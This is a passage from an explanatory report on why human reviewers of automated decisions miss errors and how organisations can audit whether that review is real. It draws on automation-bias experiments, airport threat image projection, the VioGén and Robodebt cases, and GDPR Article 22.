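Beck and colleagues also tested whether early success makes people careless. Half of the participants saw three correct figures first, and the other half saw three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the other seven. Three examples may be too few to build the trust an officer develops over months with the same model.

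The choice of participants may explain part of the disagreement between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments that found automation bias with those that did not. Five that found it used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others used experts on tasks like their own work and found much weaker evidence of the bias. The four that found none also gave experts familiar tasks. But the radiologists and most of the knee clinicians were doing familiar work too, so expertise and motivation can reduce automation bias without eliminating it.

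### Why rare errors are hard to catch

If the bank improves its model until only one proposed refusal in a hundred is wrong, the officers then have to find mistakes that rarely occur.

Psychologists have studied this problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-rayed suitcase. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did (recounted in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Earlier studies cited by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* found much the same pattern in radiologists and airport security officers as in novices.

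People can mostly still tell targets from other objects, but they start to demand more evidence before they report one, and they may also stop searching sooner. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, describes the demand for more evidence as a higher threshold.

To apply the theory to the credit officer, suppose each file makes her suspicious to some degree. Her suspicion averages 0 for sound proposals and 2 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. She stops a proposal when her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Of 1,000 proposals, 10 are wrong.

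| Threshold | Wrong proposals approved, out of 10 | Sound proposals stopped, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 305 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 66 |
| 3.3 | 9 | fewer than 1 |

Her ability to distinguish sound proposals from wrong ones is the same in every row. When she raises her threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, the share of wrong proposals she misses rises from 7% to about 31%, close to the change that Wolfe and colleagues observed.

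If stopping a sound proposal counts as much as approving a wrong one, the third row gives the fewest mistakes, about 9.5. But she would make only 10 by approving all 1,000 files unread. An employer who judges officers by their total mistakes therefore gives them almost no reason to read the files. To catch most of the wrong refusals, the bank has to let officers question dozens of sound ones and give them the time to do it.

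The figures from visual search may not apply directly to loan files. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without such feedback, people instead began to apply the rare category more broadly. A credit officer classifies files and seldom finds out whether a refusal was right, so her threshold might rise less than an airport screener's. But she may still learn from colleagues, or from the supplier's advertised accuracy, that the model is rarely wrong.

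Inattention is another explanation for the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public with targets in either 10% or 50% of the trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. An officer whose mind is wandering can miss a wrong proposal even if she has a low threshold for rejecting proposals.

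A visible failure can restore reviewers' attention, but perhaps only briefly. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. These counts are small, but interviewees also described relaxing once the system seemed to work again.

Adding more reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's judgements of each image usually reduced mistakes. But individuals in one group missed over half of the targets when these appeared in 10% of images, and combining their judgements did not help. With independent reviewers of equal ability, a majority vote reduces misses only if each reviewer catches more than half of the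 errors. If three such reviewers each miss 30% of errors, the majority misses about 22%, but if each misses 55%, the majority misses more than 57%.

### Too little time, and the price of disagreement

People tend to work faster with AI assistance. In the knee study, the average time per scan fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds. The specialists' pace hardly changed, but clinicians without training in sports medicine sped up from 16.1 seconds to 8.9. Their accuracy also rose, so the faster reading did no harm on average.

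Reviewers may miss errors when an employer turns the time AI saves into a quota. Most files take little time because the model is right, but the difficult ones have to fit into the same schedule. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. Some people interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described the same habit, and one said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless".

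More time does not guarantee a better review. The participants who checked emissions figures did not slow down for wrong ones, spending an average of 54 seconds on them and 55 on correct ones. Overall time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated before adjustment for factors such as age and attitudes to AI. After adjustment, people who took longer tended to be more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures.

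Reviewers are also less likely to reject an output when doing so takes more effort. In many systems, an officer can confirm a refusal with one click but has to write a justification to overturn it. Beck and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by making half of their participants enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. Those participants rejected fewer figures and let more errors through.

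They were still slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The extra work discouraged both useful and mistaken corrections. Whether that is acceptable depends on which mistake matters more. For a bank that relies on its officers to catch wrongful refusals, the additional missed errors outweigh a gain of two percentage points in accuracy.

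Throughput targets put reviewers under time pressure when disagreeing already takes more work than approving. Suppose the officer has six hours to clear her 140 files, and needs one minute to confirm a refusal but 15 minutes to investigate and overturn one. She can overturn at most 15 refusals and still finish. If 20 are wrong, she cannot correct them all and meet her target, however skilled she is. And if her manager counts only completed files, every correction makes her look slower than a colleague who confirms everything.

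The evidence that such targets weaken review comes mainly from workplaces. For example, naviHealth's employees were allegedly pressured to follow the program's estimates of how long patients would need care. Experiments have focused more on rewards for accuracy, with mixed results. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. It was small, and the difficulty of the task may have limited people more than their motivation did.

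In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the targets carried different rewards than when the rewards were equal. Rarity still influenced them more than reward did. A bank could therefore improve detection somewhat by rewarding officers for the wrongful refusals they find, but the reward is unlikely to cancel out the effect of seeing almost none.

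### Missing information and unhelpful explanations

A reviewer can catch an error only if she can detect it from the information she has. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They could find both by comparing the figure with the table on the screen. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules on what counted as a valid figure, even though the rules were on the same screen.

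One figure was correct, but only 21% of participants accepted it. To see why it was correct, they needed to know how companies account for the emissions from their electricity. These online workers lacked that knowledge, so more effort would not have helped much. A credit officer reading the electrician's transactions has a similar problem if she does not know how self-employed people move money between accounts.

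Summaries can hide the evidence as well. BrainFacts describes a hiring experiment in which participants made better use of an AI when they saw ratings on several factors instead of one overall score. Reminding them that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. The officer who sees only "9%, refuse" cannot check that recommendation against the transactions, even if she is reminded that the decision is hers.

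Reviewers also lack feedback on their own decisions. Professionals interviewed after the JRC experiment complained that they received no feedback on how well they or the AI had performed. Without that feedback, a reviewer can't learn which of the AI's mistakes she tends to miss.

Having the AI explain its output, a common proposal for helping reviewers spot bad reasoning, has had mixed results. The professionals in the JRC experiment saw how much each characteristic, including gender and nationality, had contributed to an applicant's grade, but they still followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Every AI recommendation came with this breakdown, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved without it.

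According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a survey of 572 clinicians in 13 US states tested explanations more directly, using nine descriptions of hospital patients. Some of the AI predictions were systematically biased, and some came with explanations based on the patient's X-ray. The biased predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and the explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. Beck and colleagues also cite research in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

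An explanation probably helps most when it points the reviewer to something she can check. "Income fell sharply in March" gives the credit officer a reason to look at the March transactions, where she might find the second account, while a chart that gives income a weight of 0.4 doesn't show her where to look.

The EDPS suggests showing reviewers how confident the AI is and training them in its strengths and limits. Clinicians in the knee study saw a confidence level beside each diagnosis, studied examples of the AI's mistakes and were warned not to rely on it completely, but automation bias still accounted for 45.5% of their errors. Every clinician received the warning, so it is impossible to tell how much worse the result might have been without it.

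*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment that did include such a group. Of the warned participants, 93% reported noticing errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of the others. Both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. Noticing that a system makes errors is also easier than recognising a particular one, so we can infer little from this difference about how many wrong outputs a warned reviewer would stop.

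### Authority on paper

A reviewer may recognise a mistake and approve it anyway because she fears the consequences of disagreeing. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system in case it later proves to have been right. A credit officer who approves a loan against the model's recommendation can be blamed if the customer defaults, but if she confirms a wrongful refusal, the customer goes elsewhere and the bank may never learn of the mistake.

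This imbalance can make it rational for a reviewer to confirm a decision she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose she is 60% sure that a proposed refusal is wrong. Overturning it is the more accurate choice, but if she expects more than one and a half times as much blame for a mistaken approval as for a mistaken refusal, confirming it is safer for her. The more unequal the blame, the surer she has to be that a refusal is wrong before she overturns it.

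Sometimes reviewers have no authority to intervene. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades when students could not sit their exams, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

More often, reviewers are formally allowed to disagree with the AI but have little support for doing so. The professionals interviewed for the JRC study saw themselves as representatives of their employer. They were unwilling to challenge its guidelines and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the JRC's full report on the study, adds that reviewers often go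 along with a biased AI when its bias suits the organisation's norms and aims. The interviews help explain the experiment's results, but with only 13 volunteers they do not establish how common these attitudes are.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-scored interview to place each unemployed person in one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could receive. Advisers could change a profile they thought was wrong, but heavy workloads, a lack of guidance and discouragement from managers made them reluctant to do so. The government abolished the system in 2019.

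An adviser who disagreed with the computer's profile had to find time to look into the case, work out for herself what would justify a change and perhaps defend it to her manager, whereas accepting the profile let her move on to the next person. Even an adviser with no particular faith in the computer therefore had good reasons to leave the profile alone. Training her to recognise automation bias would have done little to reduce her workload or the chance of having to defend a change to her manager.

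The case is better evidence of the conditions advisers worked under than of how many mistakes they approved, because some of the profiles they left unchanged were presumably correct.

### From the laboratory to the office

Reviewers' mistakes are easier to count in experiments than in workplaces because the researcher knows the right answer. A bank rarely knows which refused applicants would have repaid their loans, so it cannot easily count the wrong refusals its officers approved. Researchers may also lack access to workplace decisions. Aylin Caliskan, senior author of the University of Washington study, told HCAMag that "getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible". Her team therefore simulated the AI's recommendations and controlled how biased they were.

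Researchers usually make errors far more common in experiments than they would be at work, so that they can observe enough of them in a short session. More than half of the scored figures in the emissions experiment were wrong. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans, and the AI had reported at least one false finding on half of them. Participants who see so many errors have reason to stay alert. If errors are much rarer at work, reviewers there may miss a larger share of them than the laboratory results suggest.

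Other differences could make working reviewers more careful than the participants in many experiments, as the comparison of experts and online workers suggests. Online workers checking emissions tables have little at stake, while a radiologist or credit officer has training and a professional reputation, and may feel responsible for the person in the file. Working reviewers can also ask colleagues for help with a difficult case.

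Experiments also tend to be short. The JRC's professionals made 12 choices, while an officer with 140 files a day makes about 700 in a week. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their ten tables may have been too few to show the effects of fatigue. Their participants also had no manager who wanted the queue cleared by the end of the day.

Some findings have support from real work. *The message matters* cites an estimate that doctors miss 20–40% of breast cancers at initial screening. It also cites research with expert readers in a clinic that identified the rarity of cancer as one cause of these misses. This is strong evidence that the low-prevalence effect occurs outside the laboratory, though reading an X-ray differs from judging a loan application.

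An organisation can therefore learn from the experiments which conditions make mistaken approvals more likely, but not how often its own reviewers make them. Neither the 90% from the hiring research nor the JRC's 55% predicts what four credit officers will do with a particular model. The bank would have to test them on their own files, for instance by adding seeded cases, which contain errors it already knows about.

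## How can anyone tell that review has stopped working?

When a decision bypasses review, the records usually lack a reviewer's entry from before it took effect. Searching for missing entries will not expose a nominal review, such as a credit officer confirming every refusal in nine seconds, because the reviewer did sign. An organisation therefore needs a separate test of whether reviewers are paying attention, and that test will not reveal files that never reached them.

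Consider a benefits office whose software proposes 10,000 decisions a month. A caseworker has to check each one before the letter goes out.

### Matching decisions to reviews

The office tests for a bypass by reconciliation, comparing two separate lists that should agree. It exports every decision from the system that sends letters or changes payments, and a program looks for a review to match each one. A review counts only if it concerns the same case and proposed outcome, names an individual caseworker, and is timestamped before the decision took effect.

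Decisions can fail to match for different reasons. If there is no entry, the cause may be a routing error or an expired timer. An entry dated two weeks late means caseworkers are checking after the fact, and an entry under a shared account may come from an overnight job. Hundreds of entries in the same second suggest bulk sign-off.

The office has to start from the decision letters and check that each case was reviewed. If it starts from the review program's list and checks that each case led to a letter, everything will match, because the cases that bypassed review were never on that list. Only the letter system shows that those claimants received a decision.

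Many organisations check a random sample instead, which is much weaker. If a share *p* of decisions went out unreviewed, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 5%. So if a sample of 300 contains no unreviewed decisions, the office can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of all its decisions went unreviewed. In a month of 10,000 decisions, that could still be about 100 unreviewed decisions.

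Increasing the sample size improves detection only slowly. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten unreviewed decisions among 10,000, an auditor would need to check about 2,600 records. At that point it is easier to match all the records by computer. A bypass may also be confined to a small group, such as 40 claimants who used a new online form. A sample of 300 from the 10,000 would miss all 40 about 30% of the time.

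Sampling is still useful for checking whether a caseworker's note makes sense, which a person reading the file can judge and a matching program can't. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to document the sampling method and sample size they use to test a system, and the error rate they will tolerate. With those details, an outsider can work out how much a clean result proves.

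An organisation can defeat reconciliation by faking the missing entries. For example, a script can mark each case "reviewed" a minute before release, so the records match perfectly. To detect this, the office can submit a test claim that ought to reach a caseworker. If the records show a completed review but no caseworker received the claim, the entries are automated. A manager can also move awkward cases into a category that needs no review, so the office should count exempt cases every month and ask about any jump.

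### Checking the hours

Once the office knows that every case reached a caseworker, it can check whether the caseworkers had time to read them. If a proper review takes six minutes, 10,000 cases need 1,000 hours. Four caseworkers who can each spend 140 hours on reviews have 560 hours in total, enough for 5,600 cases. At least 4,400 cases, or 44%, cannot have had a full review.

The calculation requires no access to the files and no judgement about anyone's diligence, but it does depend on whether six minutes is a minimum or an average. The "at least" holds if every case needs at least six minutes. If six minutes is an average, and some simple cases need only two, the caseworkers could have properly reviewed more than 5,600 cases by concentrating on the simple ones, though they would have neglected the hard ones.

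An office can pass this test even if its reviews are poor, since a caseworker who has six minutes for a file may spend only nine seconds on it. A manager can also remove the shortage on paper by cutting the standard time to three minutes, so that the office needs only 500 hours. Someone outside the team should therefore time a set of careful reviews before anyone works out how many caseworkers the result would require. They should also check the available hours, because a rota may include time that caseworkers spend on the telephone or in meetings.

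### Reading the override rate

The override rate is the figure that managers most often have to hand. To interpret it, the office needs to know roughly how many overrides to expect. For *N* cases, the expected number is

*N*[*e·c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*],

where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. With 10,000 cases, an error rate of 4%, a catch rate of 60% and 1% of correct outputs wrongly changed, the office should see 240 justified overrides and 96 mistaken ones, 336 in all.

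If it sees only 100, at least one of its assumptions is wrong, but the total does not reveal which. Very different offices can produce the same number:

| | *e* | *c* | *f* | Overrides | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | about 100 | 10 |
| Weaker system, inattentive reviewers | 5% | 18% | 0.1% | about 100 | 410 |
| Weaker system, reviewers who change one case in 100 at random | 5% | 1% | 1% | 100 | 495 |

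A high rate is ambiguous too. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on an EDPS checklist, lists a poorly calibrated system, weak training and a confusing screen among the possible causes.

The bottom row of the table also shows why an override rate is a bad target. Caseworkers who hear that management expects 3% can reach it by changing cases that didn't need changing.

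Comparing override rates between caseworkers or over time is more informative than looking at a single rate. Suppose the office assigns files at random, and three caseworkers each override about 75 of their 2,500 cases while the fourth overrides five. The system's accuracy cannot explain the gap, because all four draw on the same pool of files. The fourth may be inattentive, or the other three may be changing sound decisions, and someone has to read their overrides to find out. A sudden fall in the whole team's rate also suggests a lapse in review, if the office has not updated the software and the mix of claims has stayed the same.

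### VioGén and the 95% figure

The rate at which Spanish police override the risk levels assigned by VioGén has been ambiguous for years. The interior ministry uses this system to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more violence. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines the protective measures the police must take.

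*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditor Eticas, reports that officers keep the automatic level in 95% of cases. Eticas concluded that officers were treating the level as more than a recommendation and delegating their judgement to the system. It took the 95% figure from a 2014 study because the ministry never gave it the data to measure the rate itself. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites the same study.

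The inference is plausible, and Eticas cites later research in which officers relied on the system more as the pandemic added to their workload. But attentive officers might also have a recorded agreement rate of 95%, partly because VioGén lets them raise the level but not lower it. If they thought 5% of the levels were too low and another 8% too high, they would disagree with the software in 13% of cases, but the records would show overrides in only 5%.

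Officers can also influence the level before it appears, since they fill in the questionnaire. Under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol in effect since 30 June 2025, they may complete the initial form as often as necessary until the case file goes to the judge, and the last version is definitive. An officer who distrusts a "low" result may question a witness again and change an answer from "not known" to "yes". If the level then rises, she has corrected the outcome without an override. The protocol also lets officers raise a level only when they see signs that the questionnaire's indicators do not reflect, so an officer whose concerns are all covered by the form has no grounds for an override.

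The deaths of women with low ratings do not establish whether review has stopped working either. In 2022 police in Madrid accepted a "low" risk rating for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, The Star, 2024, reprinting a New York Times investigation). In March 2026 the Madrid regional government asked for a review of the risk protocols because three of the last four women killed in the region had a low rating (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026).

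These cases are strong reasons to examine how the system rates risk, but weaker evidence that the officers were inattentive, because an officer can study a case closely and still underestimate the danger. In addition, about 87% of active cases in 2021 had one of the two lowest risk ratings, so some killings would probably occur in that group even if the ratings were informative and the officers careful.

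The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the government announced an overhaul of VioGén in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness. The new protocol abolished the lowest risk level, "unappreciated", but officers can still only raise a rating. That rule may well protect women, since a tired officer cannot lower a rating. It also means that the override rate will continue to reflect cases where officers think a rating is too low, but not cases where they think it is too high.

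A British example has the same ambiguity. Officers in Durham often followed HART, a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. The EDPS presents this as a classic case of automation bias, but frequent agreement alone cannot establish that. The EDPS also makes a sensible proposal that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should by default treat the system as if it were operating on its own. The deployer would then have to show that its reviewers make a difference, which requires a test with known answers.

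### Planting errors on purpose

The office can mix seeded cases into the ordinary queue to measure *c*, the share of errors its caseworkers catch, without guessing at the system's accuracy.

Suppose the office plants 60 wrong proposals in a month and the caseworkers catch 21. Their catch rate is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 48%. Even the top of that range is well below the 60% that the office had assumed. At six minutes a case, the test takes about six hours of reviewing time.

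With *c* in hand, the override rate becomes useful. If *R* is the observed override rate, rearranging the earlier formula gives

*e* = (*R* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

Suppose the caseworkers changed 236 of the 10,000 real cases, and a check of their work finds that *f* is 1%. The estimated error rate is then (0.0236 − 0.01) / (0.35 − 0.01), or 4%. That means the software made about 400 errors, of which the caseworkers caught about 140 and missed about 260. Across the interval for *c*, the number missed could be from about 150 to 450. More seeded cases would narrow this range.

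The office can build seeded cases by copying closed files and changing a fact, or by inventing claimants, but the letter system must block every seeded case so that no real person receives a false decision. Someone outside the review team should choose the errors. If a manager picks only swapped digits, the test will overstate how well the team catches errors, because swapped digits are much easier to spot than errors that require knowledge of the rules, as the emissions experiment showed.

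Caseworkers can also cheat by flagging every file that looks faintly odd, which raises their catch rate but produces many mistaken overrides. Measuring *f* as well, with planted cases that look suspicious but are correct, guards against this. The ICO lists a related option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as a way to ensure that reviewers' input is meaningful.

### Threat image projection

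Airports have long run a programme of this kind. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags, typically 1–4% of them. A security officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the officer examines the bag's image again without it. The system records each hit and miss.

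Threat image projection (TIP) measures officers' performance and makes threat images more common, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect. In the European Union, officers who score below a threshold must take extra training. US airports check the results every month and retrain officers who fall short.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether the scores are meaningful in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. One question was how many projections it takes to tell a good officer from a poor one, given that some images are much harder than others. They measured this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers rather than chance.

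About 100 projections per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average officer missed at least a tenth of them. That is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 projections on average. If a test has reliability *r*, a standard formula gives a test *k* times as long a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so doubling the length of a test raises its reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82.

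By the same arithmetic, the benefits office's 60 seeded cases are enough to show that the team as a whole misses too much, but not enough to judge individual caseworkers. Each of the four caseworkers sees only 15 a month, and one who catches five of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 15% to 58%. She would need nearly seven months to see 100. An office that disciplines someone over one month's result is mostly punishing bad luck, although the airport's numbers may not carry over exactly, because reliability depends on how much the reviewers differ from one another.

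Buser and colleagues also compared TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Officers whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had almost one and a half times the odds of catching the item. But officers caught a smaller share of the real items, 79%, than of the projected threats. Scores on planted errors can therefore help rank reviewers and show trends, but can overstate how many real errors reviewers would catch.

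Scores rose over the four years, perhaps partly because officers became familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of them each year, so officers could see the same ones repeatedly. Training and experience may also have helped. As more officers approached a perfect score, the test distinguished between them less well, and by the last half-year it took 189 projections to reach a reliability of 0.7. An office that reuses its seeded cases will probably see the same effects, especially if caseworkers talk to one another.

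Reviewers may also recognise a planted case because it looks wrong. Officers had already reported spotting some projections this way, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 officers search 600 images from a European airport, each shown with or without the threat. About one image in six looked artificial. Poor alignment made a threat easier to find, but the overall effect was small. Without this effect, officers would have missed 12.8% of the projections instead of 11.7%. Images of loose items in a tray looked artificial far more often than images of packed bags (45% against 7%). Reviewers may similarly recognise a planted benefits file if it is nearly empty and contains one glaring contradiction.

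TIP has another gap, which a benefits office can avoid. The airport's system did not record false alarms in a usable form, because officers also stop bags for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. An officer who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score, although the delays would soon have drawn attention.

The test programme can also fail without anyone noticing. *Aviation Security* (2016), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that airports had not sent complete TIP results to the national database in any fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, because of incompatible software and the lack of an automatic upload. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had also done no national analysis of the results it did receive. Separately, the TSA concluded in 2015 that earlier results from one of its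 covert testing programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates probably overstated officers' real performance. It hired a contractor to run independent tests.

The TSA addressed the missing data with a form of reconciliation. It began sending each region a monthly report naming the airports with no results, and officials then had to obtain the data or explain why it was missing. When one region followed up on four such airports, three supplied their data and the fourth had none because it had too few passengers.

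### Second opinions and appeals

Seeded cases test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of errors that someone thought to plant. To find other errors, the office can use a blind second review, in which another caseworker decides a real case without seeing the software's proposal or the first caseworker's decision. If the second caseworker often reaches a different result in cases where the first accepted the proposal, the proposals may be steering the first reviews.

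Blind review requires rechecking many cases because undetected errors are rare. In the worked example, a sample of 300 approved cases would contain about five errors if caseworkers catch 60% of errors and about eight if they catch 35%. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Sixty seeded cases, by contrast, were enough to rule out a 60% catch rate. Blind review is therefore better for discovering what kinds of error get through than for estimating how many.

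Two careful people can judge the same medical evidence differently, so disagreement doesn't prove that either made an error. The office therefore needs to know how often caseworkers disagree when neither has seen a proposal. A 7% disagreement rate on confirmed files is strong evidence of a problem with review if that baseline is 1%, but weak evidence if it is 6%.

A second review is no longer blind if the office sends out only confirmed refusals, because the second caseworker then knows what her colleague decided and may agree out of loyalty or haste. Mixing in approvals helps, and drawing the files at random prevents a supervisor from choosing the simple ones. When a second review shows that one reviewer has gone badly wrong, the ICO expects the organisation to have a process for re-reviewing or overturning that person's decisions.

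Appeals give an office second opinions on its decisions without extra effort, but the people who appeal are an unrepresentative group, as in the UnitedHealth case. Suppose the office issues 3,000 refusals, 60 people appeal and 24 win. Reversals are then 40% of appeals and 0.8% of refusals, and the true share of wrong refusals could be well above 0.8%.

Appeals are more useful for locating a fault than for measuring it. If 15 of the 24 successful claimants are self-employed, the office should examine other refusals of self-employed people, including those who never complained. DLA Piper argues that repeated successful appeals should lead to wider remedies of this kind as well as individual corrections. The office must also record why each claimant won, because a reversal based on a document that arrived later does not count against the original reviewer.

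An organisation can lower its reversal rate without making better decisions. It can make appeals harder to file, or settle strong cases before a ruling and leave them out of the statistics. It might also withdraw a refusal and issue a "new decision", which doesn't formally count as a reversal. The count should include every refusal the organisation changed after the claimant objected, whatever it calls the change.

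### What the log has to contain

None of these tests works unless the office recorded the right information at the time. A user name, a date and the word "confirmed" are not enough.

| Log entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Case number, the software's proposal and the software version | Linking a review to the proposal the caseworker saw, and noticing changes after an update |
| The routing rule in force and the route the case took | Counting cases that skipped review, and tracing when the rule changed |
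| Times at which the case entered the queue, the caseworker opened it and she signed | Comparing actual review times with the standard |
| The documents she opened | Checking whether she looked beyond the score |
| Her individual account | Comparing caseworkers, and spotting shared or automatic accounts |
| Her decision and reasons | Judging whether an override or confirmation was sound |
| The time the decision took effect, taken from the letter or payment system | Reconciliation |
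| The result of any appeal, and the grounds | Separating mistakes in review from new evidence |

The list of seeded cases belongs in a separate file that caseworkers cannot open.

The ICO asks organisations to log each override with its reasons, and to record what reviewers considered before their final decisions. Also asking caseworkers to write a sentence explaining each of a random sample of confirmations would divide the writing more evenly between overrides and confirmations, and show whether caseworkers can explain what they approved.

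Much of this information is in software the office buys from a supplier. DLA Piper therefore treats logging as a contract matter and suggests asking before the purchase whether the buyer will be able to reconstruct how a decision was reached, and whether the system stores overrides with the reasons for them. An office that asks afterwards may find that the supplier never kept the opening times.

Caseworkers who know what the log records can make it look as if they reviewed cases properly when they didn't. A caseworker can open every document and leave the file on her screen while she does something else, or paste the same reason into 200 cases. A text search easily finds the pasted reasons, but idle time is harder to detect, which is one more reason to judge reviewers by whether they catch planted errors rather than by how long they spend on each case. Detailed logs also subject staff to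 close surveillance, and caseworkers who resent it have more reason to do things just to look good in the log.

### Who found the known failures

Much of the public evidence about failed review came from outside the review process. ProPublica reported on Cigna's denials, and patients then sued. Michigan claimants described MiDAS's defaults in court. A recipient's lawsuit and a Royal Commission exposed Robodebt's failings. Covert tests by the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general led the TSA to retrain all its checkpoint officers in 2015.

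The attempt to audit VioGén went similarly. Eticas first asked the ministry for information in 2018, and got a meeting only after a member of parliament intervened. It offered a free and confidential internal audit, which never took place. It then worked with a foundation for survivors of domestic violence, using interviews and public court records on women killed by their partners. Eticas also noted that most published studies of VioGén came from researchers who had helped develop it or had ties to the ministry or the police.

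This record probably makes internal monitoring look worse than it is. When an office finds and repairs a routing fault within days, the fault doesn't reach the press or the courts. The known failures are the ones that internal checks did not stop, so they cannot show how often those checks succeed.

They do show that problems were sometimes detected but not acted on. Robodebt went ahead despite the warning from the government's own lawyers. If a monitoring team reports to managers whose savings depend on the system, it may find the fault and still change nothing. Its results need to reach someone who can stop the process and does not lose by stopping it, such as an internal auditor who reports to the board.

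Outsiders can take years to uncover a failure, and they depend on people who suffer a loss and suspect a mistake. If most unreviewed decisions are correct, complaints will reveal few of them, and the organisation's own records may be the only way to find the rest.

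## When does the law accept that a human took part in a decision?

If a credit officer confirms a refusal in nine seconds, her signature does not prove in law that a person took part in the decision. In the European Union, the United Kingdom and parts of the United States, an organisation's duties depend on how much a person actually contributed. The rules differ on what the officer must do and on what the organisation owes the applicant if she does not do it.

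### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

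The refusal of the electrician's loan is clearly a decision, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. The bank can dispute only the word "solely", so its case depends on what its officer did.

The bank may make a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the bank must also let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

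A nominal review therefore doesn't make a refusal unlawful by itself. But the bank can no longer argue that Article 22 does not apply, so it needs one of the three exceptions and the accompanying safeguards. The bank may never have set up those safeguards, because it believed its officers were deciding. It also owes the electrician meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. Rijo explains that a company that considers them a trade secret has to put that claim to a regulator or court and cannot just refuse to answer.

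The GDPR does not define how much human involvement is enough. The 2017 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, known as WP251, require it to be meaningful and not just a token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the software's result without really influencing it, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines do not bind courts, but most later tests derive from them.

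### SCHUFA: a score that counts as the decision

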